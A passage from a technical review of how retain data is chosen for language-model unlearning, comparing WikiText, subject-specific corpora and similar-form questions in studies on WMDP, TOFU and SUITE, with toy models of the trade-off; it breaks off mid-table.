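| RMU | 0.104 | 0.415 | 0.504 |
| Wu and colleagues' projection | 0.905 | 0.836 | 0.792 |

The projection method, which removes selected directions from the model's activations, lost only 0.07 to 0.11 with a substitute retain set. NPO and RMU scored higher, but probably because they forgot more. Most of the other methods lost about 15 percentage points on social science when language science was the only retain data, whereas most had stayed within five points of the original model when both subjects were included. This mismatch is mild compared with replacing a private corpus with web pages, since both subjects consist of multiple-choice questions from the same collection.

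Theory gives a more exact account of mismatch, though only for much simpler models. In certified unlearning, a developer adds random noise to the weights so that nobody can reliably tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, do this with a surrogate dataset in place of the original. They take one step that uses the surrogate's curvature, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation

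$$s=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set the strictness of the guarantee, and $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights before the noise. If both datasets have $n$ examples and the model has to forget $m$, the bound simplifies to

$$\Delta=\Delta_0+\frac{2mnb\,\lVert g\rVert}{(na-mb)^2}\,\mathrm{TV}$$

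where $g$ is the gradient on the forget examples, $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest curvature of the loss, and $\Delta_0$ does not depend on the surrogate. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two data distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The bound and the required noise therefore grow linearly with the mismatch. Without the extra noise, the guarantee fails. The noise had little effect on accuracy in image classification. With the most uneven split of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the unlearned model scored 76.1% on new images and the retrained one 76.2%. But a developer without the original data can't measure TV directly. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the trained model and concede that this weakens the guarantee.

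For language models, the result is mainly a warning about the direction of the effect. The proof assumes a loss with a single minimum, which large networks don't have. The TV between two text corpora may also be close to its maximum of 1. If a classifier could identify which of two corpora a document came from with 95% accuracy, their TV would be at least 0.9, even if both corpora exercised the same skills. The bound also applies to closeness to the retrained model, not to the loss of any particular ability.

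### Abilities that web text may miss

OpenWebText and WikiText contain few user-assistant conversations, little program code and few worked solutions to problems. Changes to a model's ability to chat, code or solve problems might therefore barely affect the retain loss.

The below-chance MMLU score in Klochkov's longest run is one sign of this. In Ling and colleagues' experiments, a model unlearned using gradient difference with WikiText kept an MMLU score of 50.8%, but its score on TruthfulQA, used here to test written answers, fell from 34.8 to zero. With the same retain text, RMU scored 34.5, so the forget loss must account for much of that damage.

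Marek and colleagues preserved the benchmark scores of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, with ordinary documents, but the three benchmarks test only knowledge and short reasoning. They don't show whether the model still followed instructions or held a conversation as well as before. None of these unlearning experiments tested programming or long mathematical solutions either, so a developer who cares about any of these abilities would have to test them separately. Marek and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to collect retain prompts that represent everything a chat model knows.

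### Forget content in the sample

A broad sample will usually contain some text about the forget topic. Suppose 1 document in 10,000 concerns it, and training runs for 3,000 steps with 32 retain documents per step. Training then uses 96,000 retain documents, of which about 10 would be on the topic. The chance of drawing none is roughly 1 in 15,000.

A smaller sample is less likely to include any document on the topic, but the average number of times the model trains on such documents stays the same. A set of 500 documents has about a 95% chance of containing nothing on the topic, but if one such document is included, the model trains on it 192 times over the same run.

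Each of these documents works against the forget loss, but ten in 96,000 probably do little harm, because that is only about 0.01%, a hundredth of the 1% that Bethune and colleagues found was enough to preserve broad knowledge. The risk is greater for a famous subject. If 1 web page in 100 mentioned Harry Potter, the share would reach 1%, although most of those pages would state only a few of the facts.

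Filtering takes little work because the developer needs to check only the documents used for training. Software can search 96,000 documents for names and copied passages, and a person could read every document in a sample of 500. Text generated by the original model needs the same check, since that model can also generate text about the forget topic.

Keyword filters miss facts that appear without the keyword. To test whether a model had forgotten the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues asked how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. A web page could give the answer in similar words, and a search for "Challenger" would miss it. More elaborate filters can also make mistakes. Peleg and colleagues warn that when a benchmark uses a model-built knowledge graph to separate forget facts from retain facts, it can put some in the wrong set.

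As in the *Hunger Games* example, a strict filter also removes harmless text, in this case pages about Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean. The word "Challenger" may then appear only in the forget set, and the model may learn to respond badly to the word itself. Peleg and colleagues saw this when the retain data lacked such harmless uses. After NPO, accuracy on unrelated questions containing words from the forget topic fell from 70% to 58%. One model could no longer identify the first letter to appear twice in "Challenger".

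If the developer needs to remove the knowledge itself, and not just a publisher's wording, they could also track the KL loss of each retain document during training. A document whose loss rises far above the others is about the forget topic or close to it, and a person can then decide whether to keep it in the retain set.

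## General text against subject-specific text when removing hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues used WikiText as the retain set instead of the subject-specific retain text they had collected for WMDP, because their method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. They found that retain text on a similar subject risked reteaching the model what it was supposed to unlearn. They published the unused corpora for later researchers to try.

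### The reason for choosing WikiText

Li and colleagues first called their method CUT. It pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Further tests showed that the direction didn't matter and that CUT worked by making the activations larger. RMU, the simplified version, uses a random direction and performs equally well. Li and colleagues explain their choice of WikiText when they describe RMU, but both versions damaged related knowledge. The paper's conclusion, which still uses the name CUT, reports lower accuracy in introductory virology and computer security, and the RMU results show the same losses.

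The preference for WikiText is a practical finding, and Li and colleagues give no scores for the subject corpora alongside it. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget text, its hazardous knowledge came back, but harmless text about databases or operating systems might restore much less. Dang and colleagues' finding that Adaptive RMU nearly failed with the subject corpora is more direct evidence, although they used settings from their WikiText runs.

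"Relearning" is a slightly misleading word, because RMU's retain loss only keeps activations where they were. This still conflicts with forgetting if the forget text relies on the same features.

### A one-variable model of the conflict

Suppose that hazardous text uses some feature of the model, and let $s$ be how far training moves that feature. At $s=0$ the feature is unchanged, and at $s=1$ it has reached the forget loss's target. Let $\rho$ be the overlap between the retain and forget text, defined as the share of the movement that also shows up in the activations on retain text. RMU penalises squared distances, so the total loss is

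$$(s-1)^2+\alpha\rho^2s^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(s-1)+\alpha\rho^2s=0$, and therefore

$$s=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\rho^2}.$$

The table gives $s$ for a modest retain weight $\alpha$ and for 1,200, the weight Li and colleagues used with the model Zephyr-7B.

| Overlap $\rho$ | $s$ when $\alpha=4$ | $s$ when $\alpha=1{,}200$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
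| 0.03 | 0.996 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.9996 | 0.89 |

With $\alpha=4$, full overlap blocks four fifths of the forgetting, while an overlap of 0.1 blocks almost none. With $\alpha=1{,}200$, an overlap of only 0.03 blocks half. A weight that works well with WikiText could therefore stop forgetting almost completely when the retain text is about the same subject. This may be what happened to Adaptive RMU. Lowering the weight would allow more forgetting but would also weaken the protection of everything else.

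In this model, $s$ also measures the damage to any harmless knowledge that depends on the same feature, so no retain set can separate harmless from hazardous knowledge if both depend only on that feature. Most of both kinds survives at $s=0.2$, and the model loses both at $s=0.96$.

Separation becomes possible when hazardous text also has a feature of its own. Let $s$ be the movement of the shared feature and $t$ the movement of the hazardous one, and let the loss be

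$$(0.8s+0.6t-1)^2+\alpha\rho^2s^2.$$

Without overlap, gradient descent from zero ends at $s=0.8$ and $t=0.6$. The model has forgotten the hazardous text, but harmless knowledge that uses the shared feature has also been damaged. With full overlap and $\alpha=4$, the minimum is at $s=0$ and $t=1.67$. The model forgets the hazardous text just as completely, and the shared feature ends at its starting value.

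Subject-specific text gives the better result here but needs roughly three times as many training steps, because the slowest part of the error shrinks at about 0.31 times the rate of the run without overlap. Li and colleagues tried between 150 and 500 updates. A run that stops too early, or a method that can't find the hazardous feature, would make subject-specific retain text look worse than it is. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and nobody has measured $\rho$ for these corpora. The word overlaps that Dang and colleagues calculated can't replace that measurement, because texts that share words can still produce quite different activations.

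### What the model kept and lost

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three models. The first two score columns below show accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions. Unlearning should lower this accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing. The other score columns show accuracy on MMLU as a whole and on four of its subjects.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
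|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 57.2 | 63.0 | 84.0 |
| After RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 84.0 | 22.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 82.6 | 50.0 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| After RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 34.3 | 67.0 | 58.0 |

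Unlearning succeeded on the two measures that most papers report, with accuracy on hazardous biology falling by more than half in every model and MMLU accuracy falling by no more than two points. But accuracy fell by 16 to 35 points on virology and by 20 to 38 points on computer security. Zephyr and Yi then did no better than chance on introductory virology.

These losses barely change the overall MMLU score because virology and computer security are only two of its 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally and Zephyr dropped to chance on both, its average would fall by little more than a point.

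The damage was also quite local. College biology scores fell by five points at most. Li and colleagues had left WMDP's hazardous chemistry questions out of the unlearning because they doubted the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. Zephyr's score on those questions stayed at 45.8%, and the other two models lost about three points or less.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of virology and computer security knowledge to the retain set. They argue that WikiText alone doesn't specify exactly which knowledge RMU should keep, and suggest that their subject corpora could make unlearning more precise. This is consistent with their earlier reason for avoiding those corpora, because the same text can both slow forgetting and protect related knowledge, as it does in the two-feature model.

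Their biology corpus might not have preserved knowledge of virology, however. Its keyword filter also covered virology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, so it probably removed much of the introductory material. If so, the corpus would protect college biology, which was already nearly intact, and do little for virology, which was damaged most.

A check on Yi-34B has the same weakness. Li and colleagues used the subject corpora to test whether harmless text still produced normal activations after RMU. The size of the activations on hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 updates, while on the subject-specific retain text it stayed close to the original. They take this as a sign that RMU preserves harmless knowledge. But RMU also lowered Yi's virology score from 57.2% to 22.3%. A corpus with little virology wouldn't reveal that loss, and activations can also change direction without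 changing size.

### Other methods with the same retain text

Methods that use WikiText differ widely in how much they damage related subjects, so WikiText can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues gave SCRUB, an older method, the same forget and retain data as RMU. Zephyr's computer security score fell only from 65.0% to 62.0%, and its virology score fell to 40.3%. But SCRUB also left more of the hazardous knowledge in place than RMU did, with a score of 43.8% on biology, and it made the model much worse at conversation. The score on MT-Bench, a ten-point conversation test, dropped from 7.33 to 1.43, while RMU kept it at 7.10.

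*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* allows a closer comparison because it used WikiText throughout and tuned each method separately. The results below are for WMDP's own biology forget set. Representation rerouting, a method related to RMU, turns the activations on forget text away from their original direction.

| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU | College biology | College medicine |
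|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 67.5 | 59.6 | 72.9 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Representation rerouting | 28.0 | 59.4 | 69.7 | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B | ELM | 32.3 | 50.0 | 46.3 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 71.0 | 63.8 | 74.3 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Representation rerouting | 29.2 | 53.7 | 57.6 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM | 56.7 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 60.1 |

With WikiText as the retain text, representation rerouting removed nearly all the hazardous biology from Mistral and lowered its college medicine score by one point. ELM lowered that score by 17 points and removed slightly less of the hazardous biology. On Llama-3, representation rerouting lowered the college medicine score by 20 points. On Mistral, it did much worse on cybersecurity than on biology, and the score in ordinary computer security fell from 66.0% to 26.0%. So the damage from unlearning with WikiText depends heavily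 on the method, the model and the subject. The paper doesn't give virology scores, which would have been the hardest test.

I left out the paper's RMU results because some look like errors. Llama-3 scores about 59.7% on MMLU after unlearning with each of the four biology forget sets, but unlearning with one of those sets removed no hazardous knowledge, so it should have left the score near the original 63.8%.

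The forget text mattered too. One alternative forget set contained biosecurity passages that GPT-4o-mini had selected from large general text collections. With this set, representation rerouting on Mistral lowered MMLU to 28.6%, compared with 59.4% with the expert-made set, and removed less of the targeted knowledge. The overlap model may explain this, since passages from general collections probably resemble WikiText more than research papers do, so the forget and retain losses affect more of the same features.

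### Harmless questions beside hazardous ones

Retaining on WikiText also has to preserve the model's accuracy on harmless questions that share a prompt with hazardous material. Ling and colleagues put a WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question on a subject such as algebra or accounting, and scored only the answer to the MMLU question. They also replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term from the forget topic, as in the earlier "SARS-CoV-2" test.

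In the paper's main single runs on Zephyr, RMU scored 56.4% on ordinary MMLU questions but only 29.4% when a hazardous question came first. The paper's own method, RA², scored 56.6% and 43.0% respectively. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU | With a forget-topic term | After a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
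| Gradient difference | 27.6 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 26.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 28.7 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 29.2 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

Placing a hazardous question first lowers the original model's score by only about two points, so the format alone doesn't explain why RMU loses 27 points. RMU-LAT, which adds adversarial training to make the forgetting harder to undo, has the best MMLU score of the four unlearned models but the worst score after a hazardous question. RA² closes about half of the gap between RMU and the original model.

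Forgetting need not cause these losses, because a model that never learned the hazardous material has no reason to fail at algebra after seeing a question about it. Ling and colleagues compared the unlearned models with a model pretrained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology, and with its unfiltered counterpart. On 3,000 of the combined prompts, RA²'s pattern of answer probabilities was the closest to the patterns of these two models. However, the comparison relies on a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances.

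Ling and colleagues state that they used WikiText as the retain text in their WMDP experiments, though they state this for the experiments as a whole and not for each method. Li and colleagues also used WikiText for RMU. Plain gradient ascent, which Ling and colleagues also tested, has no retain loss and so uses no retain text. The 13-point difference between RMU and RA² therefore comes from the forget loss and from how the two methods use WikiText, and is not evidence about whether biology text would have been better.

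### How RA² uses WikiText

RMU pushes a model's activations on hazardous text towards one random vector, $c\mathbf{u}$. Dang and colleagues analysed the case where this succeeds completely. The logits then scatter around $Wg(c\mathbf{u})$, where $g$ stands for the layers above the one that RMU steers and $W$ is the final matrix that turns activations into logits. Because $Wg(c\mathbf{u})$ depends on the random vector and not on the text's content, the model's next word is close to arbitrary.

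Unlearning is applied to every token in a hazardous document, including ordinary words such as "the" and "which", so the model probably processes a harmless question that follows a hazardous one as a continuation of the same document.

RA² gives hazardous text a different destination. It works in these steps:

1. It runs WikiText through the model and collects the activations at one layer, the seventh in Zephyr. From these it picks 5,000 reference vectors, called anchors, that lie as far apart as possible.
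2. For each token of hazardous text, it finds the three anchors nearest to the token's activation.
3. The forget loss pulls the activation towards those three anchors.
4. A retain loss one layer higher keeps the activations on WikiText close to the original model's, as in RMU.

With $v$ for the activation on a hazardous token, $r_j$ for an anchor and $N(v)$ for the three nearest anchors, the forget loss is

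$$L_{\text{attr}}=\mathbb{E}_v\left[\sum_{j\in N(v)}w_j\,d(v,r_j)\right],\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{-d(v,r_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{i\in N(v)}e^{-d(v,r_i)/\tau}},$$

where $d(v,r)=1-\cos(v,r)$ measures the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ sets how strongly the nearest anchor dominates. The anchors shift slowly during training as new batches of WikiText pass through the model.

The hazardous token's activation ends up among those that ordinary text produces. The later layers can still process it, presumably as something vaguer and harmless, and the model can go on to answer the next question. The nearness of the anchor also matters for forgetting. When Ling and colleagues pulled every token towards a weighted average of all the anchors, average accuracy on the hazardous questions was 47.1%, compared with 29.4% for the standard method.

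In one example, the question is which pigment makes plants green. RMU correctly answers "chlorophyll" when the question appears alone, but produces gibberish when a note about a biosecurity review precedes it. RA² answers correctly both times. When a similar note precedes a question about which blood cells carry oxygen, RA² names red blood cells but garbles some of the words.

### How much the direction explains

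The cleanest evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which Ling and colleagues pushed hazardous activations away from the anchors instead of toward them. They kept the retain text, the retain loss and the strength of the forget loss the same.

| Version of RA² | Hazardous biology | MMLU | After a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the anchors | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| Push away from the anchors | 29.5 | 57.1 | 24.0 |
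| Pull, with a weaker retain loss | 27.3 | 55.3 | 29.3 |

Pushing away removed just as much hazardous knowledge and gave a slightly better MMLU score, but accuracy on harmless questions asked after hazardous ones fell to chance. Ling and colleagues then tried a range of angles between the two directions. MMLU stayed between 56.7% and 57.3%, while accuracy on harmless questions asked after a WMDP question varied from 23.5% to 44.6%. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have seen little difference between the best and worst of these models.

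The last row shows that the retain loss matters too. Reducing its weight from 260 to 80 lowered the MMLU score only slightly, but lowered the score after a hazardous question by almost 14 points. WikiText can evidently help protect harmless answers in hazardous contexts, even though it contains few such examples.

Some other results make RA²'s advantage look smaller. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, RA² scored 50.6% after a hazardous question, against 44.5% for RMU and 73.0% for the original model. RMU also lost nearly 16 points on ordinary MMLU on Qwen3-8B, so its losses are not as small on every model as they were on Zephyr. In another test on Zephyr, NPO without any anchors scored 45.3% after a hazardous question, slightly above RA² at a similar level of forgetting, but its MMLU score was lower, at 54.2%. Adding the anchors and RA²'s retain loss to NPO raised the two scores to 49.1% and 57.3%.

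Ling and colleagues also report how well the original model does on combined questions, which *BLUR* did not. On the WMDP part of that benchmark, when a hazardous question is added to a harmless one, the original model's answer to the harmless question overlaps only 0.24 with the answer it gave before. RMU's overlap with the original falls from 0.56 to 0.13 and RA²'s from 0.57 to 0.17. RMU's proportional drop is about the same as the original model's, so most of the drop in this test seems to come from asking two questions at once. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of damage, because the added question hardly affects the original model's performance there.

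None of these tests shows whether RA² would preserve knowledge of virology, because they average over all of MMLU. Virology makes up little of that average, and most of the questions concern subjects far from the forget set. Ling and colleagues also didn't draw the anchors from biology text. Doing so would be an interesting experiment, since the anchors determine where hazardous text ends up. Anchors from harmless virology text might preserve more of the subject, or they might leave hazardous text too close to where it began.

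### Retain sets built from single tasks

*CLUE* uses retain sets that each exercise one narrow skill, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or judging whether a film review is positive. It also uses the retain data to determine which parts of the model to protect.

Once *CLUE* has located the components that matter for the forget and retain sets, it treats their connections as logical conditions. Suppose the model can still give hazardous answers if either component A or component B works, while the retain task needs both B and C. Forgetting then requires changing both A and B, but the retain task requires leaving B and C alone, so only B is in conflict. *CLUE* trains components like A with the forget loss alone and components like B with both losses.

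Conflicts were common. When hazardous cybersecurity was paired with the film-review task, 44.2% of components were in conflict and only 3.7% mattered to the forget set alone. With the pronoun task, the figures were 32.3% and 15.7%. Text on an unrelated subject can therefore depend on many of the same components as hazardous text. Even so, $\rho$ may be small, because one component can handle many features at once.

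Using a single task as the retain set protected that task but did little to protect other abilities. With the pronoun task as the retain set, accuracy on that task's test questions rose from 72.9% to 99.2%, while average accuracy on a broader set of tests fell from 62.4% to 45.8%. The broader set includes the same pronoun dataset, probably with different wording, and the model scored only 61.0% on that version. The model seems to have learned the format of the retain questions more than the skill.

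Adding more tasks to the retain set improved general accuracy but weakened forgetting. *CLUE* attributes this to each new task bringing more components into conflict. This is the same trade-off as in the one-variable model, but it comes from widening the retain set instead of moving it closer to the forget topic.

The comparison with MMLU as the retain set needs care because MMLU is also one of the tests. A model trained on MMLU questions should do well on MMLU even if it loses other knowledge. The general average is affected too, because its twelve scores include MMLU and two of the tasks that *CLUE* could draw for the other retain sets. When seven tasks are drawn at random from twelve, the retain set includes slightly more than one of those two on average. Both kinds of retain set therefore overlap with about one twelfth of the test, so the comparison behind the finding that seven tasks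 were enough to match MMLU is not obviously unfair. However, both retain sets consist of exam-like questions.

*CLUE* calls MMLU the default retain set for WMDP, but Li and colleagues used WikiText for RMU and kept MMLU for testing. WikiText contains no multiple-choice questions, so RMU's small loss on MMLU is evidence that training on ordinary prose can preserve knowledge tested in a format absent from the retain set. If a model is instead trained on MMLU questions, a high MMLU score may only reflect that training.

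## Which related knowledge needs retain examples of its own

With WikiText as its retain set, RMU kept general ability nearly intact but damaged knowledge of virology and computer security. A developer could add retain examples related to the forget set, but "related" has several meanings. Suppose a model has to forget J. K. Rowling. Mark Twain shares her profession, and Emma Watson is linked to her through the Harry Potter films. Nelson Mandela has no connection with her, but "When was Nelson Mandela born?" has the same form as a question about Rowling that the model should no longer be able to answer. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) compared these three kinds of neighbour.

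### Profession, linked people and sentence form

Chang and Lee made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten public figures, including actors, singers, politicians and business leaders. The forget set had 150 question-answer pairs, which GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia pages. The profession group had 150 questions about other people with the same professions. The linked group had 182 questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to a target's page and are linked from it. The form group had 212 questions about people in none of the other groups. Chang and Lee kept only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning.

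To measure similarity of form, they had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organisations, titles and awards with a placeholder. They then compared the masked questions $s_1'$ and $s_2'$:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(s_1',s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|,|s_2'|)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Two questions with a similarity of at least 0.75 count as having the same form, and those with 0.4 or less count as having different forms. Chang and Lee looked for clusters of at least three forget questions with the same form, then put new names into the masked versions. Every question in the profession and linked groups differed in form from the forget questions, so the comparison separates form from topic.

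However, the measure is crude. "Where was {X} born?" and "When was {X} born?" have a similarity of 0.89 because they differ by two edits, even though the answer to one is a place and the other a date.

Chang and Lee first ran four forget losses without any retain data: gradient ascent, NPO, a loss that trained the model to answer "I don't know", and DPO, which trained it to prefer a refusal to its original answer. They tuned each run to reach a similar level of forgetting. They also ran the experiment on TOFU, forgetting 1% of the authors. In that run, the profession group consisted of other authors, and there was no linked group. The table shows what percentage of its original score each group lost. The score averages four measures of how well the answers match the correct ones.

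| Forget loss | Same profession | Linked people | Same form | TOFU: other authors | TOFU: same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43 | 42 | 51 | 42 | 35 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| "I don't know" | 74 | 72 | 77 | 71 | 64 |
| DPO | 70 | 76 | 82 | 55 | 42 |

For the public figures, the form group lost the most with every forget loss, although its questions were about people unconnected with the targets. When Chang and Lee varied the learning rate and the number of epochs across eight settings, the form group still lost 3 to 15 percentage points more than either of the other groups. Questions that shared both form and topic with the forget set lost even more.

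The TOFU results don't support the same conclusion. The paper reports that the form group fell further there too, but according to its printed scores, that group fell less with three forget losses and by the same amount with NPO. Each TOFU group had only 34 questions. All TOFU questions come from one prompt, so even those that count as different in form may resemble the forget set in other ways.

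### Form or the fact being asked for

Questions with the same form usually ask for the same kind of fact. If birth dates are easier to damage than other facts, a group of birth-date questions will lose more however they are worded. Chang and Lee tested part of this explanation by having GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question. The same-form group still lost more than a group with different forms (56% versus 49% with gradient ascent), so wording alone can't explain the damage. Chang and Lee conclude that the underlying meaning matters too.

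But the same-form group's score fell further in this test because it started higher. It dropped from 0.702 to 0.310, while the other group's dropped from 0.617 to 0.313, so the model did about equally well on both after unlearning.

They also replaced the people in the questions with companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. If resemblance to the target mattered most, scores on these questions should have fallen less than scores on questions about people. With gradient ascent, they fell by 79% to 84%, compared with 51% for people. This would be strong evidence that form matters more, but the table of results seems to contain copying errors. Gradient ascent and NPO have identical scores in all four non-human categories, and DPO's score for people is 0.721, compared with 0.135 in the main results. The model also scored lower on the non-human questions before unlearning,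 which may have made those facts easier to lose.

More direct evidence comes from the gradients of individual facts. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) computed the weight update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in the small model Llama-3.2-1B. They compared its direction with the updates for other facts using cosine similarity, which is 100% for identical directions and 0% for unrelated ones. Facts about other capitals had a similarity of 84%, while facts such as "water contains hydrogen" had only 7% to 10%. German and Spanish translations reached about 50%, but Russian and Portuguese ones were much less similar. The overlap therefore depends partly on the relation between a country and its capital, and partly on the exact words.

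We can use these similarities to estimate roughly how far damage spreads. Let all gradients have length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the gradients of the forget fact and a retained fact. A small gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ raises the loss on the forget fact by $\eta$ and on the retained fact by $\eta c$. At $c=0.84$, the step damages the model's knowledge of an unrelated country's capital almost as much as its knowledge of the target.

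Now add $k$ retain examples and assume that the retain loss is strong enough to block any change that would affect them. If every pair of facts has the same similarity $c$, the two losses rise by

$$\eta\left(1-\frac{kc^2}{1-c+kc}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \eta\left(c-\frac{kc^2}{1-c+kc}\right).$$

Suppose instead that the retain examples have a similarity of 0.08 to each other and to both facts, while the two facts still have a similarity of 0.84 to each other.

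| Retain examples | Rise in forget loss | Rise in loss on the other capital | Damage per unit of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One capital | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Ten capitals | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Ten unrelated facts | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Retaining ten facts about capitals helps protect a capital that isn't among them, whereas retaining ten unrelated facts has almost no effect on it. This protection also slows forgetting, because the update can use only what is specific to France, so a step of the same size produces less than a fifth as much forgetting. Real gradients have different lengths and change during training, so the table illustrates the mechanism, but the size of the effect may differ in practice.

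Sondej and colleagues demonstrated this kind of protection on a small scale, with one fact about Italy protecting a fact about Spain. They used "The capital of Italy is Rome" to identify the parts of the update that would damage facts about other capitals, and removed those parts. They then checked whether the remaining update still removed "France's capital is Paris" and whether it harmed "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which the filter had not used. Filtering whole rows and columns of the weight matrix, instead of single weights, cut the damage to the Spanish fact from 33% of the forgetting effect to 5%.

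### Each kind of neighbour as the retain set

Chang and Lee next used each group as the retain set, with either a KL or a cross-entropy loss, and tested the model on all three groups. They again tuned the runs to similar levels of forgetting. The table shows the scores averaged over the four forget losses.

| Retain set | Retain loss | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
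| Original model | – | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| None | – | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Same profession | KL | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Linked people | KL | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Same form | KL | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Same profession | Cross-entropy | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Linked people | Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Same form | Cross-entropy | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The form group was the best retain set for preserving answers to questions of the same form. As a share of the original score, it preserved 14.7 percentage points more than the average of the other two sets with cross-entropy, and 7.35 more with KL. It also did as well as or better than the other sets on most of the remaining tests, even though those questions share neither its form nor its people. The exception was the linked group's questions, where retaining the linked group itself worked slightly better with cross-entropy.

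The cross-entropy result on the form group may partly reflect memorisation, since the paper seems to use the same questions for training and testing. Memorisation can't explain the scores on the other two groups. However, most of the form group's lead on those two groups with KL comes from gradient ascent. Averaged over the other three forget losses, its lead over the next best retain set is less than 0.02.

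With KL, the profession and linked groups did no better overall than using no retain data. A retain loss did prevent collapse in the MUSE results, but Chang and Lee compared runs at similar levels of forgetting. A retain loss makes forgetting harder, so a run with one needs stronger or longer unlearning to forget as much, and the extra damage can cancel the protection. Individual runs were also erratic. With gradient ascent and KL, the profession group scored 0.287 after the model trained on it, while the linked group, which the model had not trained on, scored 0.408.

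The evidence that form matters is fairly good, but the evidence that it matters more than topic comes from one set of ten people. Chang and Lee did not test a general pretraining sample in either role, and they note that their results may not apply to hazardous knowledge or copyrighted text.

### Sixteen degrees of distance

SUITE, the dataset that Peleg and colleagues released in July 2026, covers more kinds of neighbour. It has four forget topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro generated retain topics in up to 16 tiers of decreasing closeness, which the researchers checked by hand. For the Challenger disaster, the tiers include:

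- Tier 0: the space shuttle Challenger itself, apart from the disaster
- Tier 1: the loss of the shuttle Columbia
- Tier 3: the Chernobyl disaster
- Tier 8: the Hindenburg disaster
- Tier 10: the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge
- Tier 12: the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope
- Tier 15: the International Space Station

Tiers 0 to 10 each have 25 training questions and 25 test questions. Tiers 11 to 15 have only test questions, so they measure whether protection extends to topics outside the retain set.

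Three other groups of questions test different kinds of resemblance. The form questions have the same structure as forget questions but are about something unrelated, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. The shared-word questions use terms from the forget set in another sense, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep. The general-knowledge questions have no particular connection with the forget set.

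The order of the tiers is debatable. A shuttle carried the Hubble telescope into orbit, yet Hubble is placed further from the Challenger disaster than a 1940 bridge collapse is. The far tiers are also easier, at least for the Challenger topic. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 64.8% of the questions in tiers 11 to 15 but only 33.2% in tiers 1 to 10. Scores from different tiers are therefore comparable only relative to the original model's score on each tier.

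Peleg and colleagues compared training on SUITE with training on data modelled on LKF, an earlier benchmark about lesser-known historical facts. The LKF-style data had retain questions from tiers 1 to 5 only, which NPO memorised while losing some of the surrounding knowledge. The table shows how the methods performed on SUITE's test questions after each kind of training. A forget fact counts as recoverable if any version of the question gets the model to reveal it. JensUn++, the paper's own method, trains the model to refuse forget questions and to keep its original predictions on retain questions.

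| Method | Recoverable facts, LKF-style data | Recoverable facts, SUITE data | Retain average, LKF-style data | Retain average, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
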